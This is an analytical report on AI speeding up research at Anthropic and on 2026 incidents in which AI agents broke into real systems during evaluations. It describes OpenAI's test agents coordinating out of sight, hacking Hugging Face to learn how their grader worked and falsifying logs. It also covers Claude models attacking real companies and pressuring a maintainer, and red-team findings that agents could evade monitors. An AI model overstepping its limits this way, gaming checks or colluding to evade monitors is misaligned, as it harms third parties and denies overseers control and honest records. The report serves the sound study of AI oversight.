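The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. But when AI makes coding faster, a researcher might run five quick experiments instead of spending a day working out which one to run. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, allowed for this with a standard economic model. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under the model, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, an eightfold increase in code would raise her total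 output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

In Kwa's model, the eightfold rise in code is also evidence against a strict bottleneck. If every piece of research needed fixed proportions of code and other work, researchers who spent half their time coding could use at most twice as much code. They wrote eight times as much, so either code can partly replace other work or many of the new lines are worth very little.

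Some of the eightfold increase in lines of code probably comes from AI making code longer. In a 2025 METR trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes a rough central value of 1.83, which cuts the eightfold increase to about 4.4. If AI also speeds up routine code more than important code, the gain in research output falls to about 2. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa has seen METR staff redo a project's whole statistical method for a single check. A post on Redwood Research's blog cited this kind of extra code in guessing that engineers might be less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90 percent of their code.

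Research also needs computing power for experiments, so a laboratory speeds up less than its researchers do. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed-up is the speed-up of labour to the power 0.55 times the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power stays constant, a 2.8-fold speed-up of labour gives an overall speed-up of about 1.8 (2.8^0.55). This is the estimate for an eightfold increase in code, before any discount for wordy or useless lines.

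The October filing reported a far higher figure, with daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times its 2024 level, according to Infobae. The same two steps would convert that into an overall speed-up of about 2.8. This calculation is much less trustworthy than Kwa's because, at 45, the result depends heavily on how easily code replaces other work. Kwa's result barely depended on this, but only because 8 is close to *e*², or 7.4. Outside evidence suggests a lower figure, and the simplest explanation is that the value of the added code has not kept up with its length.

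### A quarter of the research

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. It published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with figures on the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic sampled work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, extracted about 15,000 tasks, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was on a scale proposed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no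 part, to AL5, where no people are needed. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level request while people only supervise. No task reached AL5, but more than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

Using Claude as the judge is an obvious weakness. In Epoch's November tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people, and a judge with that bias might also give AI too much credit for joint work. Having people rate a sample without seeing Claude's ratings would show how large the problem is.

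The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent may also overstate how abruptly AI's contribution changed. Suppose that contribution follows a bell curve across tasks, and a task counts as "led by AI" when the contribution exceeds a fixed threshold. If the threshold starts 2.4 standard deviations above the average, about 0.8 percent of tasks exceed it. If the whole curve then moves up at a constant speed for six months, until the threshold is only 0.64 standard deviations above the average, the share reaches about 6 percent after three months and 26 percent after six. The jump by itself is therefore not evidence of acceleration.

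Tasks also differ in importance. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's research in the autumn and found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. But researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

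### What researchers think AI saves them

The most direct way to find out how much AI helps is to ask the people who use it. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's researchers put the gain from Claude Opus 4.6 at a median of 2 times in February 2026. Their average estimate for its successor, Mythos Preview, was 4 times. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the informal estimate among Anthropic staff was about 12 times by November.

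METR's 2025 trial gives good reason to doubt such answers. Experienced open-source developers worked on a series of issues, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent (METR, 2026).

That result is now out of date. The models were much weaker, and Kwa attributes part of the error to developers' inexperience with AI, which is no longer a problem at Anthropic. METR's later data give some evidence of a speed-up, and its conversations with participants suggest that AI helped them more in early 2026 than a year before. But METR considers the new data very weak evidence about how much more. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several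 agents at once. Kwa adds that developers had become so unwilling to work without AI that METR could not run a proper trial. If people refuse to give up AI for the tasks where it saves the most time, the remaining tasks will understate how much it helps.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent said that AI had tripled the speed of their work but multiplied its value by only 1.4 to 2. For March 2025, close to the time of the trial, respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

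Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used a survey of this kind as evidence that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said that the survey had too few respondents, that its answer options were too coarse, and that people are poorly calibrated about such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it.

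METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field of research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's original case relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Outsiders therefore could not have checked much of that case.

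### Fitting a line to a capability index

If AI is speeding up research, models should eventually improve faster. Models soon answer almost every question on any single benchmark correctly, after which it can't measure further improvement, so the Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one score. An analyst plots each model's score against its date, then fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. If the earlier line rises *b*₁ points a year and the later one *b*₂, progress has accelerated by a factor of *b*₂/*b*₁.

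Two lines will nearly always fit old data better than one, so the analyst also needs to check whether the second line improves predictions. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to data from 2023 onwards and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of its four measures. On those three, the best description was one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which are trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine the exact rate.

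METR applied the method to Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on training, headcount, AI use and benchmarks, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

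The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, although METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

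The result depends on choices about which reasonable analysts could differ, and METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

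A single large jump can also look like a change of pace. Suppose scores normally rise 15 points a year, a bigger model adds 7 points once, and progress then returns to 15. The gain that year is 22 points, nearly 1.5 times the usual rate. To test this, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different sets of models in *dprkay's Shortform*. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fitted the data quite well. The jump doesn't explain all of the faster progress, because the scores of internal models released to staff afterwards kept rising faster than the old trend.

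### What caused the acceleration

A company can make its models more capable by training them with more computing power or by finding better methods for building and training them. Cotra treats overall capability as the product of the two. Finding better methods also takes computing power, because researchers need it to run experiments.

How soon a feedback loop could take hold depends on whether better models come mainly from bigger training runs or from better methods. AI systems doing research could contribute much sooner if methods matter more, because otherwise they could do little to speed up progress until someone built more data centres.

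METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration but thinks that other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. The public can't check that guess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep information from competitors. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reports that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

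The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic may instead have adopted the training method behind reasoning models later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in this way until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Two accelerations would have made the leading models improve about four times as fast as before, but each company appears to have had only one.

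The public data fit this explanation well. If the explanation is right, METR's baseline was also an unusually slow period for Anthropic, which METR lists among the ways it could be wrong. Nostalgebraist observes that progress at both companies was roughly linear after the change, as expected from a one-off improvement in method. A feedback loop seems to require progress that keeps accelerating.

Cotra's analysis shows how progress could follow a straight line even while AI's contribution grows. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company whose computing power and human workforce grow at their old rates would need ever more help from AI to keep improving at the new, faster pace. Distinguishing this from nostalgebraist's explanation would take direct evidence of how AI affects the research, and most of that evidence is redacted.

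Cotra also calculates how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress. Let *a* be the fraction of normal progress that comes from better methods, with the rest coming from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, methods must improve (1 + *a*)/*a* times as fast for total progress to double. That is 3 times as fast if *a* is one half and 2.5 times if *a* is two thirds, and it approaches 2 as *a* approaches 1. Better methods require both labour and experiments, and if the two are equally important, labour must speed up by the square of that multiple. Cotra's range for the labour speedup is roughly 4 to 9 times at first, rising to perhaps 10 by now because ideas have become harder to find.

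Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate from earlier in the year that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it then observed, or some 40 times the old productivity. The post's own guess is that about 5 times would be enough. If METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, Anthropic's estimate was much too high, since even the staff's own figure in November was only about 12 times.

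| Date in 2026 | Source | Speed-up of researchers' work | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic researchers on Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 times | Not given |
| Spring | Anthropic on Mythos Preview | 4 times, by researchers' own estimates | "Well short" of an AI-caused doubling |
| Spring | Todd, using Greenblatt's estimate | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| July | Kwa, from code output | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
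| August | Anthropic's public Risk Report | Not given | Less than 2 times |
| November | Anthropic staff, informally | About 12 times | Not given |
| November | METR | Not given | About 2 times, from all causes |

### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangers from its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met when two conditions hold. First, Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

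Anthropic's question has changed over the year. Its February argument was about whether a model could automate research. In April, it wrote in the Mythos Preview system card, a document describing the model and its risks, that it was well short of a sustained doubling attributable to AI. The July rule counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This makes the rule a better early warning, because Anthropic can act before the acceleration appears in test scores, but it also makes the date the threshold is crossed depend on private forecasts.

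Whether the threshold has been met could depend on small differences in wording. Suppose progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, as METR guesses. AI alone would then have raised the pace from 1 to 1.8, just short of the doubling that April's wording requires it to cause. The July rule requires the total pace to double and AI to be a plausible cause, so the same facts arguably satisfy it.

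Anthropic applies the rule to itself. In August, it reported publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of the leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

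METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment that same week and concluded that Anthropic had already met it. All three applied Anthropic's definition to largely the same records, but their dates for crossing the threshold range from July to some time after November.

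METR could publish its disagreement because Anthropic had given it access. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions affected METR's findings. METR acknowledges that it might lose access in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on automated research as depending almost wholly on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It concludes that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

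### Who starts, steers and stops the loop

People at Anthropic still start the research by deciding to train a model, paying for the computing power and giving agents their high-level tasks. There was no AL5 work in August, which means Claude did not run any measured kind of task without human involvement.

Whether people are still steering the research is harder to assess. In April, Anthropic said the acceleration was mainly in engineering, not "research judgment", which suggests that people were still choosing what to investigate. They therefore keep the most important decisions, but only if they have time to understand them. For the quarter of the work that Claude led, people mainly supervised, and human review was already the slowest step in producing code. A company could relieve that bottleneck by hiring more reviewers, slowing down the agents or letting more code through unread. All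 three would change the speed-up figures, but only the last would reduce human control.

Software also does most of the supervising. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 an automated system examined more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents before they took effect and blocked over 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. Another system checks finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to staff, who can read that many carefully but have to trust software to choose the right ones.

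Decisions about resources can also steer AI development. A company that shifts computing power from safety research to capability research may change the course of its AI without changing who leads the work. Anthropic has published its own figures on how it split computing power between the two for one week in July. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR had reached a conclusion.

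The blocked actions show that software can stop an agent from taking a particular step, but not whether people could halt the whole research programme, or whether a company would choose to while its competitors carried on. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses a narrower brake proposed by Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI. Companies would adopt common limits on their models, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss generally means a stronger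 model. Kaplan wants to avoid self-improvement without human oversight and welcomes shared measures, but he cautions that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn to solve scientific problems and write code. If nostalgebraist is right that this stage produced Anthropic's acceleration, a limit on loss alone would not have detected it.

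## Incident reports and monitoring from outside

Any means of slowing or stopping AI development depends on somebody noticing a reason to use it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure, and nobody there knew which model was behind it. The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, but the next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to find out whether they had reached any of OpenAI's data.

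### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent receives a target program and a description of one weakness in it, and must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another.

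Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and agents stuck on those tasks caused most of the trouble. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents that found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server, whereas early press accounts described a single rogue agent. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face in which they ran commands on its production servers, took credentials, and copied private code and data.

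Most of them wanted to learn how OpenAI graded the test. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for how they got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing much the same, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

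Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of its own AI monitoring and locked the agents out on 13 July, two days after they first got into its production servers. By then, most of the attackers had already stopped. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks some outside process probably killed them. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it can't have stopped them in response to it.

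OpenAI got its own alert on 19 July, when agents were breaking further into its research systems. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that the intruder in its systems had taken some of the same credentials. Neither company could have identified the attacker as quickly from its own records, because OpenAI hadn't seen the damage at Hugging Face, and Hugging Face hadn't seen which model caused it.

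### Cases found in old logs

OpenAI made its disclosure public on 21 July, and Anthropic began to search its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

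In one case, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, and kept going after recognising that it was real. In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One was at a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further in. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

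While gathering material for METR in August, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts that the review had missed. It contained a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task but could not, and went on to break into third parties' systems.

The UK AI Security Institute's case differed because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. The institute's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), says Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project in July and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked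 three companies.

| System and date | Who brought it to light | Time until discovery | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About 2 days for Hugging Face, 8 for OpenAI's first alert | Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI shut the models down |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic, from old logs | About seven months | Over long before anyone knew |
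| Claude Opus 4.7, April or later | Anthropic, from old logs | Up to about three months | Over before anyone knew |
| Claude Mythos 5, April or later | Anthropic, from old logs | Up to about three months | PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour |
| Anthropic research model, April or later | Anthropic, from old logs | Up to about three months | The model stopped by itself |
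| Claude Mythos 5 in the UK test, July | UK AI Security Institute | About a month at most | No harm, according to the institute |

When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into. Neither had noticed.

### Whether Hugging Face was a loss of control

Whether and when AI escaped human control in the Hugging Face case depends on the definition of escape. Where the case begins is also a matter of choice, because OpenAI's agents had been overstepping their limits in training since May.

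| Definition | Does the case meet it? | Date it would give |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No; recovery took weeks of work but was not extremely costly | None |
| International AI Safety Report and Singapore Consensus, 2025 | No; there was a clear way back once OpenAI looked | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably; OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents | By late May, when staff saw agents ignoring their limits |
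| California's SB 53, injury provision | No; nobody died or was hurt | None |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, read literally | Yes; the agents exceeded their intended scope | 8 July, or 8 May if training counts |
| *The Missing Boundary* | Yes; unauthorised actions changed outside systems | 9 July, or 26 May if training counts |
| Stix and colleagues' scale | A deviation, unless losses passed about $1.4 billion | Only after someone adds up the losses |

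The 2026 report's definition is harder to apply than it looks in the table. Its first condition is that AI systems operate outside anyone's control. For twelve days in July, nobody at OpenAI was directing, correcting or restraining these agents, although the means to stop them existed all along. Similarly, if a driving instructor falls asleep, her brake pedal still works, but she can't use it until she wakes up. She has not lost control under the strict definition, because she can easily regain it, but she might have under the EU's wording.

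It is less clear whether SB 53's separate provision on deceptive models applies than whether its provision on injury does. The agents did try to falsify records, but mainly to fool an automated grader, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they aimed to hide from people. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act doesn't help here, since it doesn't depend on any loss of control.

*The Missing Boundary* reports that on 9 July, agents took over a program that a customer of another cloud company was running, a day before anyone found working Hugging Face credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in an unrelated training run had already used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face on 26 May. OpenAI found no evidence linking that episode to the July attack, but the agents had still changed something in the outside world without authorisation.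 An auditor who had seen only the July logs would therefore date the first known unauthorised change more than six weeks too late.

The rule also relies on accurate logs. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied. The agents had developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The examples METR caught were small, obvious trials, and it cannot rule out subtler ones. It had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception by its AI analysts but is not confident that it would have. If the logs are false, two auditors using them would still agree on a date, but that date could be wrong.

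Chin and colleagues ask who has control and at what level, which suits this case better than a single verdict on whether control was lost. OpenAI could still end its test, but Hugging Face briefly lost control of some of its servers to systems it could block but not switch off.

### Open doors and what went through them

Crowcroft and the University of Sydney's Riemer and Peter attributed the July breach to poor security. Much of what came out later supports them. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials to a shared server, its staff let a run continue after an alert, and evaluations resumed within days of a serious compromise. Anthropic's models had an open route to the internet, so they did not have to defeat a barrier. In July, Anthropic judged its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

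By September, Anthropic had changed its view. Its researchers re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation. Clearer evidence that it was not made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now calls the problem biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets relying so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

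METR's evidence about OpenAI's agents supports the same conclusion. Agents often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted one.

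Both readings can be true. Anthropic agrees that sealing the test environments would have prevented its incidents, but weak security alone can't easily explain why some models did more harm than others in the same environment. In a simulated copy of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how they would behave on the real internet.

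Chance also affected the outcome. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, and the company first took this as an encouraging sign. When researchers re-ran the episode, the model usually continued the attack.

OpenAI attributes the incident to both weak safeguards and a model that training had made very persistent. It found that the most serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to that model. An investigator who blames security would look for the day someone set up the server badly, while one who blames the model's conduct would look for a change in behaviour that built up over weeks of training and may have no specific date.

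OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the outside investigators, says it "might be the last one we get". The agents showed no sign of aiming for lasting power, and METR did not examine whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances. The case is therefore strong evidence that large groups of agents can do serious damage for the sake of a test score, but much weaker evidence about a system that aims to escape permanently.

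### The shutdown in July and the pause in September

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, its agents did not stop it from ending the tests. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that everything running on that family of research models was shut down. On 25 July, it halted all training and use of the main model. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version that was still running with little traffic. Nobody has suggested that this version was hiding, but OpenAI had wrongly believed for six days that the shutdown was complete, even though it wanted the models off and owned the computers they ran on.

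*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* divides the handling of an incident into detection, verification, response and recovery, but covers only the last two. In July, detection was by far the slowest step. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, but the decisive alert didn't come until 19 July. It then took only another day to work out what had happened and start shutting things down.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes the company made after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains those models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

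The pause is good evidence of control, in the sense of being able to stop, and of a willingness to stop despite the drawbacks. The halt system is more limited evidence. Its 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order, and in July it took eleven days for anyone to give it. The system also covers only jobs on OpenAI's own computers, so it could not stop a copy of a model on someone else's servers, though OpenAI has reported no such copy.

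Whether the order would come sooner now depends on monitoring. In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported that two researchers from METR and Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing and found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors OpenAI had in place on 21 July. The paper also reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

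A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its three main incidents. Its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this sort of behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because, like Claude, it accepted the argument that Claude was in a simulation.

METR had concluded in its Frontier Risk Report that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. The July attack fits that conclusion, although it was larger than the word "small" suggests and the investigation started late.

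### What outsiders could see

Three weeks before the attack, Bollinger and colleagues published a study of whether people outside governments and AI companies could detect a loss of control from open sources. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and human rights investigation, and used two threat models. In the first, a power-seeking agent escapes its environment and gathers resources. In the second, an institution deploys an agent legitimately, and the agent gradually does more than its operators realize. They consider the second more urgent because it needs no new capabilities. Their example is an Amazon coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

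The July agents fit neither model well. Like the power-seeking agent, they left their environment and collected credentials and computers. But they were pursuing the task OpenAI had set them, as the second kind of agent does.

The researchers list 12 observable traces and rate how feasible each is to monitor and how much it would reveal. Only two rate high on both: transcripts in which users report manipulative or disobedient AI, and work that is far too thorough or sophisticated for its purpose. They rate unexpected connections or copying across infrastructure as highly revealing, but low on feasibility unless regulators provide access. They conclude that monitoring from open sources is "partially feasible and worth building now", but that on its own it can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

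The July attack was an unplanned test of the list. The structural trace that the researchers consider most reliable is traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models, because an escaped agent would have to send its reasoning through one of them. That traffic would probably have revealed nothing in this case, since the agents were running at OpenAI, where anyone would expect to find OpenAI's models. The mismatch between sophistication and purpose was extreme, since hundreds of agents broke into a company to get a better test score. But Hugging Face could see only the sophistication, because the evidence of the purpose was in OpenAI's logs. The agents also left some public traces by storing files and publishing datasets on outside services, but an outsider who found them would still have needed a reason to suspect an AI company's test.

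Another of the study's findings is better supported. Several strands of the study suggested that people check agents less as the agents prove useful, so monitors should also watch how people respond to agents. The alert on 27 June worked, and the responders understood roughly what the agents were doing, but they let the run continue. A monitor that watched only the agents would have recorded this as a successful detection.

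After the event, outsiders depended on what the companies chose to publish. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the 23 pages available in late July from Hugging Face, the victim, with the seven bullet points from OpenAI, whose models carried out the break-in. OpenAI's full technical report came out on 26 August, along with METR's. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built from published reports, dates the incident to 11 July, which is a sensible date for the break-in. But nobody could have added the incident before 16 July, and the entry names OpenAI only because OpenAI came forward.

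### Collecting reports from users

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already uses one of the study's two best-rated methods. Its Loss of Control Observatory collects conversations and agent logs that people have shared publicly and looks for scheming, deception and similar behaviour. Bollinger and colleagues credit it with documenting hundreds of real incidents. A member of the centre advised them on their study. Unlike laboratory tests, these reports come from ordinary use, and collecting them doesn't require any company's permission.

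A report reaches the collection only if a user notices something and decides to post it. Suppose agents delete files without permission 10,000 times in a month and falsify logs just as often. If users notice 80 percent of the deletions but only 2 percent of the falsified logs, and one in a hundred of those who notice posts a report, the collection gains 80 deletions and two falsified logs. A reader would conclude that deletion was forty times as common. The bias is worst for well-hidden actions, which matter most, because users can't report what they don't notice.

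Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. If the number of reports doubles, agents may be behaving worse, twice as many people may be using them, or users may have learned from a news story what to look for. One well-documented case is enough for the centre to show that a kind of behaviour happens outside the laboratory. To estimate how often it happens, the centre would also need to know how many conversations went normally, and the companies have those figures. Users' reports could not have covered the main model in the July attack, because only a few people at OpenAI ever used it.

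### METR's proposals for disclosure

Soon after the attack became public, METR called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to establish the motives behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. It preferred that independent researchers do this work, or at least review it. METR has also published a proposal for keeping outsiders better informed about the risk of developers losing control of their most advanced systems.

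METR's own investigation at OpenAI shows the access a voluntary arrangement can provide, and its limits. Over six days on the premises, three investigators received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and OpenAI invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. They say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. But OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The agreement also excluded three questions that METR had wanted such investigations to answer: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR stands by its conclusions, but says that the risk of discouraging future invitations from companies influenced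 some of its judgement calls in drafting the report.

To work out when control was lost, the public would need to know when each alert came in, who saw it, what they decided and when the company last confirmed that it could stop the system. OpenAI has now published much of this for one incident. People outside the company couldn't have asked for it in June because they didn't know about the incident.

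### Why silence proves little

On 23 June, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a real case of loss of control, which was correct according to the public record. By then, OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages for six weeks, and Claude models had broken into real systems in January and April. None of these incidents meets the strict definition of loss of control, so the statement may still be true, but the public record would have looked the same if one of them had met it.

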